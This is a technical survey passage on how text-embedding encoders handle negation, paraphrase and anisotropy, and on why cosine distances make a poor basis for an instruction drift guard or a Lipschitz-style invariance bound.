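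Frias first drew a similar conclusion but later withdrew it. Reversals had moved the embedding less than restatements did in all 180 comparisons, by factors of 2.6 to 10.3, but they had also kept far more of the original words. With word overlap held constant, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

### The 2 × 2 design

To separate meaning from wording, Frias gave each original sentence four variants. Two lead to the same decision as the original and two to the opposite one, and within each of these groups one variant shares many words with the original and one shares few. For the instruction "Withhold the study drug if the patient reports chest pain", the variants could look like this (the sentences are illustrations and do not come from the corpus):

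| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Withhold the study drug if the patient mentions chest pain. | Nobody whose chest hurts may get trial medication. |
| Opposite decision | Administer the study drug if the patient reports chest pain. | Anybody whose chest hurts should get trial medication. |

The corpus covers two tasks: judging whether two hypotheses are distinct and judging whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Each task has ten original sentences, so each of the eight cells holds ten pairs, for 80 pairs in all. Frias matched the word overlap without running any encoder, so the matching could not favour one of them. The test covered nine configurations of seven encoders, including the one the drift guard uses, nomic-embed-text-v1.5 with its vectors cut to 256 dimensions.

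All nine configurations separated high from low word overlap almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.975 to 1.000. This is partly because the design placed the two levels of overlap far apart. For smaller differences in overlap, AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.93.

At fixed overlap, separating the same decision from the opposite one was harder, and the encoders differed greatly. AUROCs ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with medians of 0.740 and 0.728 on the two tasks. The drift guard's configuration scored 0.535 and 0.440, no better than guessing. But the two strongest encoders did well on the most relevant comparison, between reversals and paraphrases that both kept about 72% overlap. One from the BGE family scored 0.900 on the first task and 0.790 on the second, and mxbai scored 0.895 and 0.820. These encoders evidently represent the difference between an instruction and its reversal, which contradicts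 the common belief that embeddings cannot represent negation.

Each value is imprecise because it is based on ten pairs of each kind. The confidence interval for the score of 0.900 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons at matched overlap were clearly better than chance. A single annotator labelled the pairs, and one language model wrote all of them in the style of short software and clinical instructions. The study is therefore stronger evidence that some encoders can make the distinction than it is for any ranking of encoders.

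A much larger test on natural text also favours the encoders. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, collected pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit. They paraphrased each sentence by translating it into German and back, and kept only paraphrases that preserved every number and name. For 98.8% of the 3,932 test paraphrases, the cosine from a BGE encoder was higher with the sentence that had the same meaning than with the contradicting sentence from the same pair. The edits mostly changed a number (61%) or a name (21%), and only 1% added or removed a negation. Encoders thus usually order such pairs correctly when the paraphrase keeps the words that state the facts, but the test does not cover restatements that replace most of the words.

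### The drift guard and the failed repairs

Frias tested the working guard on 56 edits that broke an instruction's meaning and 15 faithful rewrites. The guard raises an alarm when the cosine falls below 0.60. The broken instructions had cosines from 0.832 to 0.9997 and the faithful rewrites from 0.869 to 0.993, so the guard approved all 71. Even changing "withhold" to "administer" gave a cosine of 0.9608.

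The count of 0 out of 56 mainly shows that the threshold was too low. The overlap between the two ranges is more serious because it means a different threshold would not have helped much. Even with thresholds tuned on the test data, balanced accuracy reached only 0.573 on one corpus and 0.550 on the other. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of broken instructions caught and the share of faithful rewrites approved, so guessing gives 0.5.

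At least one kind of edit was harder than negation. The AUROCs below measure how well cosine separates each kind from the faithful rewrites. Values under 0.5 mean that the broken instructions usually had the higher cosine.

| Kind of edit | First corpus | Second corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
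| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

These corpora do not control for word overlap, so the values measure how the guard performs on naturally written edits, not what its encoder could distinguish. The ranking is still worrying for a safety check, because a changed dose or a weakened "must" can do as much harm as an added "not", and a tester who tries only negations would miss both.

Frias then tried three repairs, fixing every setting before evaluating them on the guard's two corpora. The first replaced the guard's encoder with mxbai and gave balanced accuracies of 0.485 and 0.433. Better encoders do not make a single threshold work, because the best threshold depends on word overlap. In the 2 × 2 corpus, the best thresholds for high and low overlap differed by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine, with a median difference of 0.264.

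The second repair fed both the cosine and the Jaccard word overlap into a small statistical model. Frias had predicted this would work. It reached 0.750 on the first corpus but only 0.533 on the second, which came from a separate writing session. Faithful rewrites had overlaps with their originals of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first corpus and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second. A correction based on how one author reworded instructions did not transfer to the other corpus.

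Frias's third repair used an entailment classifier, which reads both texts together. Its AUROC fell from 0.831 on the first corpus to 0.533 on the second. Because the second corpus has only 40 texts, the interval around 0.533 is wide (0.36 to 0.71), and the result does not rule out a modest benefit.

### The condition on L

Reversals and rewordings pull L in opposite directions, like the questions about Austria and Australia and their rewordings. Suppose a reversal lies at distance d₁ from its original and must change the model's output by at least Δ. Suppose a faithful rewording lies at distance d₂ and should change the output by at most ε. Then L has to satisfy

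L ≥ Δ/d₁ and L ≤ ε/d₂.

Some L satisfies both conditions only if d₁/d₂ ≥ Δ/ε.

Changing "withhold" to "administer" gives a cosine of 0.9608, or a distance of 0.28. If the output must change by 0.9 in total variation, L must be at least 3.2. The faithful rewrite with the lowest cosine, 0.869, is at a distance of 0.51. If the output may change by at most 0.1 for this rewrite, L can be at most 0.2. No value of L meets both conditions. With L = 3.2, the bound for the rewrite is about 1.6 (3.2 × 0.51), which is vacuous because total variation never exceeds 1.

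The values 0.9 and 0.1 are illustrative. The two pairs come from different source sentences, so a local bound could use a different constant around each, but the global form of graded invariance needs one constant that works for both. The conflict also does not depend on which pairs are chosen. Even the most distant of the 56 edits, at a cosine of 0.832, needs an L of at least 1.55 for an output change of 0.9, while the closest faithful rewrite, at 0.993, allows an L of at most 0.85 to keep the change within 0.1. Edits that require a smaller output change would narrow this gap. For instance, weakening "must" to "should" might call for only a moderate shift.

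With these values of Δ and ε, a reversal must lie nine times as far from the original as a rewording does. Two unit vectors can be at most 2 apart, so a rewording more than 0.22 from the original (a cosine below about 0.975) fails the condition no matter where the encoder places the reversal. An AUROC cannot show whether an encoder meets this condition, because it reaches 1 whenever every rewording is closer than every reversal, even if the distances differ by only 1%.

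Other functions of the cosine do not solve the problem. If a reversal is closer than a rewording, it stays closer under any function that rises with distance. Frias found one program that projected finished embeddings into hyperbolic space, and proved that this leaves the ranking of texts unchanged. When the rewording is already closer, a steeper function can increase the ratio of the reversal's distance to the rewording's. For example, 1 − cosine grows with the square of the straight-line distance, so it turns a ratio of 3 into 9, but it brings back the problem with chains of small steps.

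### Training and reweighting for negation

Changing the encoder itself is more promising, because it can change the order of the distances. Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023) made an early attempt in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, which adapted the widely used encoder MPNet into NegMPNet. They collected contradicting sentence pairs, produced more with a program that adds or removes negations, and trained the encoder to place a sentence closer to its paraphrases than to its negated versions. On a benchmark of translation errors, the encoder's sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65 and its sensitivity to opposites from 0.07 to 0.24. Its sensitivity to replaced numbers, one of the two kinds of edit that Frias's guard handled worst, rose only from 0.01 to 0.02. Scores for text classification improved, but the score for retrieving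 documents that answer a query fell from 43.1 to 36.1.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the dimensions that register negation. The cosine of two embeddings is a sum with one term per dimension. For each dimension k, Cao takes its term in the cosine between a text and a paraphrase, subtracts its term in the cosine between the text and its negation, and averages the result over many examples. A high average, v̄ₖ, means that the dimension helps to place the paraphrase closer than the negation. The weight of the dimension is then

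wₖ = exp(a·v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a·v̄ⱼ),

where a sets how strongly the weights favour the helpful dimensions. Multiplying each coordinate of an embedding by its weight gives a new embedding. Apart from the rescaling to length 1, this is a special case of the matrix Σ that Mukherjee and colleagues learn for fairness metrics, with all entries off the diagonal equal to zero.

Cao first measured how encoders treat negation without the weights. Among sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, eight recent encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negated original in 77% of cases on average. Reweighting raised this to 82% and lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings by only about one point. On a harder test that combines negations with opposites, the same weights raised accuracy only from 58.6% to 61.0%, but training on 200 examples from that test raised it from 59.2%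 to 73.7%. For graded invariance, this means that a small set of judged pairs from the intended task can help noticeably, while weights learned on one kind of negation may not work for another.

HedgeMPNet, also derived from MPNet, was trained on more varied examples. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to write four kinds of negation and two kinds of hedged, or less certain, version for each of 31,000 sentences. In a retrieval test with pairs of contrasting queries, HedgeMPNet ranked the documents correctly for both queries in 40.6% of pairs, compared with 18.1% for NegMPNet and 8.1% for MPNet. Guessing would give 25%. The average over 56 general datasets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, although the retrieval score dropped from 43.1 to 35.8.

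Cosines from these papers show how much the improvement helps the bound. If L is Δ/d₁, the lowest value the reversal allows, the bound lets the output for the rewording change by up to Δ·d₂/d₁. The last column of the table gives this amount for a required change of 0.9. In the polar bear example, the original is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and the rewording is "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". In the climate example, the original is "Global warming is real", the reversal calls it a hoax, and the rewording adds "There is no doubt that".

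| Example and encoder | Cosine, reversal | Cosine, rewording | d₁ | d₂ | Change permitted on the rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants, SONAR (*Text Corpora as Concept Fields*) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.27 |
| Polar bears, BGE base (Cao) | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 1.56 |
| Polar bears, mxbai (Cao) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 1.13 |
| Climate, MPNet (Truong and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
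| Climate, HedgeMPNet (Truong and colleagues) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The first three bounds are vacuous, and the fourth is nearly vacuous. With HedgeMPNet, the bound is informative, but it still permits a change of 0.45, far more than a tolerance of 0.1. These sentences are the papers' own illustrative examples, so the figures aren't averages.

HedgeMPNet is also unlikely to help with weakened obligations. It is trained to place a hedged sentence, such as "I will probably go to school", close to "I will go to school". In one of the tests, Truong and colleagues likewise give hedged statements the highest similarity score. This suits their purpose of separating hedging from negation. But "should" weakens "must" much as "will probably" weakens "will", so an encoder trained on these pairs may place a weakened instruction even closer to the original.

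Detecting changed numbers seems to require a separate distance. Banerjee and Usbeck train a second set of vectors, alongside the ordinary embedding, to be far apart when sentences contradict each other. Their contradiction score is roughly a squared distance between these vectors. In a test with five sentence templates, two sentences with the same number but different templates scored about 5% as high as two sentences with different numbers. Taking the square root, the sentences with different numbers are about 4.5 times as far apart, a much better ratio than in any row of the table. But the vectors represent little besides the number. "The town had 7 residents in 2010" and "The team won 7 games that season" lie close together, and 6 is as far from 7 as it is from 90. Such a distance could only supplement a general one, for example by adding the two squared distances, and Banerjee and Usbeck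 did not test that use.

When a single vector has to represent everything about a sentence, training it to register small edits can worsen retrieval. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained four encoders to push a sentence away from versions with a changed negation, a changed spatial relation or swapped roles, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Retrieval on unfamiliar datasets fell by 8 to 9% for three small encoders and by 40% for a larger one. The cosines for negations and spatial changes dropped, but no consistent margin separated edited sentences from genuine matches. Part of the drop in retrieval may have come from the training examples, which paired each sentence with an identical copy as its match and so gave the encoders no practice in keeping rewordings close.

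Ralev and colleagues also state an informal theorem that if an encoder keeps texts with shared content close together, no fixed cosine margin separates all reversals from all paraphrases. This would rule out a single L that meets both conditions for every pair, because such an L places every rewording within ε/L and every reversal beyond Δ/L. They adapt the argument from results about an idealised encoder for images and text, and do not give a full proof for text alone. In their experiments, a small network that compared the two texts token by token rejected the edited sentences more reliably than the cosine did. But its score need not obey the triangle inequality, so it could replace a threshold check more easily than it could serve as d.

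### Newer encoders on contradictory statements

Newer encoders still have this problem. Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?*, tested more than 20 encoders on statements from ontologies, which are formal catalogues of concepts and their relations. For each statement, a language model wrote a paraphrase and a false version with similar wording. For example, one original defines online chat accounts as a subclass of online accounts, and its false version makes them a subclass of online e-commerce accounts. The best encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, placed the paraphrase closer than the false version in 73.9% of cases. When the false version used almost the same wording as the original, its accuracy dropped to 57.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Larger or newer encoders did not always do better. The Qwen3 encoder with 8 billion parameters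 did no better than the one with 0.6 billion, and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B scored 21.7% overall and 13.5% on the hardest cases.

The false versions deliberately share more words with the original than the paraphrases do, so the test resembles the natural but unbalanced comparison that Frias warned about. Scores far below 50% therefore show that wording dominates the cosine, but they don't prove that the encoders lack the relevant information. Training on similar examples raised MPNet's accuracy on the hardest cases from 42.7% to as much as 98.0%, even though the test used different ontologies. But the trained encoders often did worse at arranging concepts into a hierarchy. Babaei Giglou and colleagues conclude that the encoders had partly learned to recognise patterns in the generated false statements. A near-perfect score on one kind of reversal is weak evidence that an encoder's distances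 will work for other kinds.

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a Jina model, on whole documents. Each document was edited to support the negation of one of its claims, and the original and edited versions were scored for similarity to a search query. The Qwen3 encoder scored the original higher in 56% of cases and the Jina encoder in 52%, with median differences of about 0.01. BM25, an older method that counts matching words, scored the original higher in 69%. The queries name a topic and take no side on the claim, so giving both versions similar scores is not in itself an error. Two documents can also be equally far from a query and still far from each other, so the result matters more for retrieval systems than for the distance between two prompts.

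### How far harmless edits move an embedding

The upper limit on L depends on the distances that an encoder assigns to harmless edits, and some experiments measure these distances directly. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) inserted either an article or the word "not" at random places in Dutch and English sentences. Both edits add one word, so the amount of added text cannot explain a difference in their effects. For each encoder, they plotted the edited sentences' similarity to the originals, with one curve for articles and one for negations. They call these plots concept separation curves and measure the area that the two curves share, from 0 for complete separation to 1 for identical curves.

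The results depended heavily on the encoder and the text. The Dutch encoder GroNLP had a shared area of 0.02 on short descriptions of job skills, but 0.29 on Dutch web text of all lengths and 0.94 on English web text. Two other encoders stayed above 0.94 on all the texts. The shared area doesn't show which kind of edited sentence is closer to the original. With the older FastText model, negated sentences were closer than sentences with an extra article, yet its area of 0.67 looks better than those of the two encoders above 0.94. Random insertion also produces many ungrammatical sentences, and encoders may react to these in unusual ways.

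In several cases the curves moved closer together as sentences got longer, probably because one word makes up less of a longer text. Prompts for language models are often much longer than these sentences. If adding "not" to a long prompt moves the embedding by only 0.05 but must be allowed to change the output by 0.9, L must be at least 18. The bound is then vacuous for every pair of prompts more than 0.056 apart.

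Full rewordings are a harder test than an extra article. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) used the language model Gemma 3 27B to paraphrase the sentences in nine standard English similarity tests, then scored five encoders again. The encoders' rank correlations with human ratings, times 100, fell by 3.9 points on average and by 10.5 on the worst-affected test. Larger encoders were no steadier. Three Qwen3 encoders with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters lost 4.2, 5.5 and 5.0 points, respectively.

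Some of this loss may reflect real changes of meaning. Gemma rated the similarity of its paraphrases to the originals at 4.26 out of 5 on average, and three other language models gave between 4.22 and 4.68. No person checked the English paraphrases. The encoders' scores also depend only on the order of the pairs, not on the distances. Still, the losses tend to grow with the amount of rewording. In a first comparison of three paraphrasing models, four of the five encoders lost the most on Gemma's paraphrases, which changed the most words. A tester who measures d₂ only on light edits will therefore probably overestimate the largest L that still protects full rewordings.

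## Anisotropy: how crowded embeddings change the bound

The distance between two prompts depends on both the texts and how the encoder spreads its embeddings. Many language models crowd their embeddings into a narrow part of the space, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity and lie close together. The effect of this anisotropy on graded invariance depends on whether it shortens all distances by the same factor.

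### From word vectors to sentence vectors

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) is an early and widely cited measurement of crowding in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, language models that give each word a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence. For every layer, Ethayarajh sampled 1,000 word occurrences at random and averaged the cosine similarities between their vectors. The average would be 0 if the vectors were spread evenly over all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in layer 12, the last layer. Upper layers were generally more crowded in ELMo and BERT too. Only ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, showed no crowding.

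A cosine is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of a word means that the uses are nearly identical if the average cosine between random words is 0, but less alike than two random words if that average is 0.99.

These were word vectors from models trained to predict text. Sentence encoders usually get further training with a contrastive loss like the one in SimCSE, which spreads the vectors out. Gao and colleagues explain this by showing that, for very large batches, the loss splits into one term that pulls matched pairs together and another that pushes all other pairs apart. The second term is at least the average cosine over all pairs divided by τ, so training that lowers this term also holds the average cosine down. This limits how far the embeddings can concentrate in one direction. The eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise cosines add up to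 the number of sentences, and when all the cosines are positive, the largest eigenvalue cannot exceed the sum of all entries. Lowering that sum leaves more of the fixed total for other directions.

Average cosines still differ between contrastively trained encoders, partly because developers choose different values of τ. With SimCSE's τ of 0.05, a sentence whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight in the loss. With τ = 0.01, as in the encoder E5, it gets about 148 times as much. Differences of a few hundredths are then enough to make the loss low, so the encoder can leave all its cosines high. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, found that 82.6% of the sentence pairs in a standard similarity test had a cosine of at least 0.8 under E5, although people gave only 24.5% of the pairs a similarity rating that high.

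### A few dominant dimensions

The crowding in general language models comes mostly from a few dimensions. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged each dimension's term in the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of words from Wikipedia. In two layers of XLNet, one of the 768 dimensions contributed more than 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's final layer, the dominant dimension had a mean value of 180, while the mean over all other dimensions was close to zero.

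Timkey and van Schijndel distinguish two ways a dimension can dominate cosine similarity. If its value is large but nearly constant, it adds about the same amount to every cosine, and the differences between pairs still come from the other dimensions. If its value varies a lot, it also affects which pairs look similar. To test for the second case, they deleted the top dimension and compared the new cosines with the old ones. The new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones in XLNet's last layer, and only 5% in BERT's layer 11. The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, and setting them to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. A distance based on them is therefore a poor guide to both meaning and the model's behaviour.

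### A shared direction only rescales L

Suppose that every embedding contains the same fixed component:

e(x) = √a·u + √(1−a)·v(x),

where u is a unit vector shared by all texts, v(x) is a unit vector that depends on the text and is perpendicular to u, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The cosine of two embeddings is then a + (1−a)·cos(v(x), v(y)). Substituting this into √(2 − 2·cosine) gives

d(x, y) = √(1−a) · ‖v(x) − v(y)‖.

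The shared direction multiplies all distances by √(1−a) and changes nothing else. With a = 0.99, two texts with perpendicular v have a cosine of 0.99, so they look nearly identical, and every distance is a tenth of what it would be without u. Making L ten times as large gives exactly the same bound, because 10L · d/10 = L · d. The condition for reversals also stays the same, because it compares the ratio of two distances with the ratio of two output changes.

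Keeping the old L would make the bound false. When a = 0.99, no two embeddings can be more than 0.2 apart, so with L = 1.5 the outputs for any two prompts could differ by at most 0.3 in total variation. A model that gave confident, correct answers to a geography question and an arithmetic question would violate this bound.

### Uneven spread can reverse an order

No choice of L can correct for an embedding that stretches some directions more than others. This example uses two coordinates to describe a small patch of the embedding space, where the unit sphere is almost flat. The original prompt is at (0, 0), a harmless rewording is at (0.3, 0), and a different question is at (0, 0.2). The output may change by at most 0.1 for the rewording and must change by at least 0.9 for the different question. The table shows what happens when the first axis shrinks and the second stays the same.

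| Scale of first axis | Distance to rewording | Distance to different question | Closer text | Largest L for the rewording | Smallest L for the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Different question | 0.33 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Rewording | 0.67 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.20 | Rewording | 6.7 | 4.5 |

Halving the first axis reverses which text is closer, and only in the last row can a single L meet both requirements. Shrinking both axes equally cannot help, because it raises both limits on L by the same factor. Shrinking the first axis helps in this example because that axis carries wording and the second carries content, and it would do harm if the roles were swapped.

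The common measures of anisotropy differ in which of these effects they detect. Average cosine similarity mainly detects a shared direction. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) explains that it approaches 1 when the mean of the vectors is far from the origin and is 0 when the mean is zero, regardless of how the vectors are spread. The paper prefers IsoScore, which depends only on how the variance is distributed. IsoScore is 1 if all directions have equal variance and near 0 if one direction has almost all of it. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports both measures for each layer of a model. Reporting both also makes sense for graded invariance, since changing L can solve only one of the two problems.

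### Long and short texts

Crowding can also differ between regions of the space. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) found such a difference between long and short texts while checking Liu's earlier conclusion that Reddit comments by conservative users became more alike after late 2022. That conclusion was based on embeddings from DeBERTa, a language model not trained for sentence similarity. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the apparent difference between conservative and liberal users remained, which showed that changes in comment length had produced most of it.

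With DeBERTa embeddings, random pairs of comments with fewer than 15 words had an average cosine similarity of 0.879, and random pairs with more than 120 words averaged 0.970. These averages correspond to root-mean-square distances of 0.49 and 0.24. An L of about 2 is just large enough to allow completely different outputs for two typical short comments, but it allows a change of only about 0.5 for two typical long ones. Raising L to 4 would allow completely different outputs for long comments too, but would make the bound for short ones twice as loose as necessary.

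Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths to hold content fixed. With a BGE encoder, which is trained for sentence similarity, the average cosine rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150, so typical distances fell from 1.05 to 0.88. With an MPNet encoder, the average stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. A tester can therefore avoid most of this problem by choosing the right encoder, but contrastive training alone does not guarantee that an encoder will avoid it.

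Length also affects the distance between a short text and a long one. In the formula above, suppose a is 0.88 for the short text and 0.97 for the long one, close to DeBERTa's averages. Even if both have the same v, and so differ only in length, their embeddings are 0.18 apart. That is almost three quarters of the typical distance between two unrelated long comments. A faithful but much longer rewording of a short text could therefore be that far from the original.

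### The same L under different encoders

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compares 19 encoders, and its average cosines show how much the scale varies. The distances below are calculated from those averages. The fourth column gives the L at which the bound becomes vacuous for two random sentences at that distance.

| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Typical distance | L at which the bound is vacuous | Variance in the largest dimension |
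|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 1.40 | 0.71 | 0.3% |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 0.2% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.78 | 1.28 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 15.0% |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.09 | 11.2 | 41.1% |

A bound with L = 1.2 is thus nearly useless if the distance comes from all-mpnet-base, because it allows any outputs for typical unrelated prompts. With GPT-2's embeddings, the same L would limit the output change between typical unrelated prompts to about 0.11, which no useful model could satisfy. L is meaningful only for a specified encoder, so values for different encoders cannot be compared.

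Comparing E5-large with Qwen2.5-7B also shows that average cosine is not enough to judge whether changing L can correct the bound. E5-large has the higher average cosine, but no single dimension holds more than 0.2% of its variance. An L about 1.8 times as large as for all-mpnet-base would make up for most of the difference in scale. In Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model rather than a trained sentence encoder, one dimension holds 15% of the variance, and no change of L can correct for that.

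Tacheny compared cosine similarities from six encoders with human ratings of 1,379 sentence pairs. The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.86. But pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.70 to 0.76 (out of 1) under three of the encoders, and only about 0.2 under e5-base and gte-base. A cut-off at 0.8 accepted 17.5% of all pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another. In *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), two encoders also largely agreed on the order of 18,785 pairs of idioms from different languages, but a fixed cut-off kept very different numbers of pairs with each.

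Tacheny fits an increasing function for each encoder that converts its cosines to human similarity ratings. This reduced the average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair from 0.18 to between 0.07 and 0.08. It could not remove the gap, because two encoders disagree about which of two pairs is more similar in 8 to 15% of the possible comparisons, and an increasing function preserves each encoder's order. On two datasets with different rating instructions, the converted scores were too low, although the encoders still agreed with one another about as well. The converted scale therefore depends on who rated the pairs and what instructions they followed.

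Using 1 minus the translated score as the input distance creates new problems. One of the functions is an S-shaped curve that never reaches 1, so even two identical prompts would be some distance apart. Another, beta calibration, does reach 1, but for nearby texts this distance grows in proportion to d^(2b), where b is a fitted parameter. If b is above one half, many small steps again add up to less than the direct distance, as they do with 1 − cosine.

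### Whitening and other corrections

Whitening tries to repair the embedding space itself. It subtracts the mean embedding, rotates the axes so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. All directions then have equal spread. If C is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, the new distance is given by

d_w(x, y)² = (e(x) − e(y))ᵀ C⁻¹ (e(x) − e(y)).

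The whitened distance has the same form as the distances that fairness researchers learn from people's judgments, with C⁻¹ as the weight matrix. But its weights come from corpus statistics rather than from anyone's judgment of which differences should count. Whitening therefore changes the specification. A model may satisfy the bound before whitening and violate it afterwards with an equally reasonable L, or the reverse.

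A bound for one distance implies only a loose bound for the other. If the standard deviations along the rotated axes range from σ_min to σ_max, then d is at most σ_max·d_w, and d_w is at most d/σ_min. Converting a bound to the whitened distance and back therefore multiplies L by σ_max/σ_min. For GPT-2, where one coordinate accounts for 41% of the variance and the other 767 account for the rest, this factor is at least 23.

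The result also depends on the corpus used to compute C, so anyone who reports a bound in whitened distance has to publish the matrix along with the encoder. Gao and colleagues tested SBERT, an earlier sentence encoder, with and without whitening. On the 2012 edition of a yearly similarity test, it scored 70.97 without whitening, 69.65 with C computed from a general collection of sentence pairs, and 52.91 with C computed from the test sentences themselves. On the 2013 edition the order reversed, with scores of 76.53, 77.57 and 81.91. Gao and colleagues also found that whitening spreads embeddings more evenly but moves sentences with similar meanings farther apart.

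Subtracting the mean does not by itself change d, because the same vector drops out of every difference. But practitioners usually then rescale the centred vectors to length 1. In the idealised case of a shared direction, this restores v(x). In real data, some texts lie closer to the mean than others, and rescaling magnifies their differences the most. Liu and Shu demonstrate this with stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser. Writers who had seen an idea from a language model wrote stories that were more alike than those of unaided writers, by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations depending on the encoder. After centring and rescaling, the same stories appeared less alike, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations.

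### Whether anisotropy does harm

Researchers disagree about whether uneven spread is a defect. Rudman and Eickhoff tested this with I-STAR, which adds λ·(1 − IsoScore*) to the training loss. IsoScore* is a version of IsoScore that stays reliable on small batches. A positive λ pushes a model towards even spread, and a negative λ pushes it away from it. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine standard tasks, including sentiment classification and question answering, and averaged five runs for each combination.

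Using a negative λ to make the spread less even gave higher scores than ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task. Most gains were below one point, though BERT's share of exactly correct answers on the question-answering task SQuAD rose from 78.8% to 80.0%. I-STAR also had two extra settings to tune, which may explain part of these gains. An older method that penalises high average cosine lowered that average and shifted the mean of the vectors, but on the one task reported it left the spread about as uneven as before, with IsoScore* between 0.004 and 0.007.

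Parupudi reached a less favourable view of anisotropy by keeping the embeddings fixed and comparing cosine with 18 other formulas on seven datasets of sentence similarity, paraphrase and entailment. Nine of the 19 encoders counted as crowded because a single dimension held more than 1% of the variance. The best alternative formula raised the rank correlation with the correct labels by an average of 0.055 for these nine, from a base of 0.324, and by 0.001 for the ten well-spread encoders. Training mattered only through its effect on the geometry. E5-Mistral, which is crowded despite its contrastive training, benefited from the alternatives, but multilingual BERT, a plain language model with well-spread vectors, did not.

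The best single alternative to cosine, with a gain of 0.053, replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and correlates the ranks. A coordinate of 180 among values near zero then counts only as the largest of 768. To test the explanation, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance. In the crowded encoders, this raised cosine's correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage, while removing ten random directions eliminated only 10% of it. In the well-spread encoders, removing the top directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, so those directions held useful information. Whitening shrinks these directions the most, which is a reason not to apply it to a good sentence encoder by default.

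The well-spread group includes E5-large and its multilingual version, whose average cosines are about 0.7. This fits the derivation above, because a shared direction compresses the scale of the cosines without changing their order, and a rank correlation depends only on the order.

The two findings are compatible because fine-tuning trains a classifier on the vectors, and the classifier can learn to give a dominant direction little weight. Rudman and Eickhoff also cite work arguing that good classification needs tight clusters, and that spreading the vectors evenly prevents them. Graded invariance computes distance directly from the embeddings, with no trained layer in between, so it is closer to the case Parupudi studied. A sentence encoder whose embeddings are well spread is therefore a better choice for testers than raw hidden states from a general language model.

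If only a crowded encoder is available, one option is a rank-based distance. If ρ is the correlation between the ranks of two embeddings' coordinates, √(2 − 2ρ) is a straight-line distance between standardised rank vectors, so it obeys the triangle inequality. However, a tiny change in an embedding can swap the ranks of nearly equal coordinates, and many such swaps can produce a sizeable distance. Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, avoids this problem and also obeys the triangle inequality, but its gain over cosine was only 0.028.

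### The distance-to-distance ratio

*Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert, 2026) makes a more unusual proposal, comparing distances before and after a language model processes two texts with the same number of tokens. It scales the input word vectors to length 1, measures the straight-line distance between the two vectors at each position, and takes the largest distance as d_in. The same steps on the model's output vectors give d_out, and the score is d_in/d_out. When a single word differs, d_in is the distance between the two words out of context, and the score is high if the model's processing brings the texts closer together.

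Qureshi and colleagues ran the test on 500 excerpts from *Dracula* and *The Hacker Crackdown*, averaging 46 words each. They replaced one, two or three words in each excerpt, once with synonyms and once with random words. After one replacement, the cosine between averaged output vectors hardly distinguished synonyms from random words, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.94 across excerpts. The ratio visibly separated the two sets, with a correlation of 0.47. After three replacements, the ratio's correlation rose to 0.67, while the cosine still hardly distinguished synonyms from random words.

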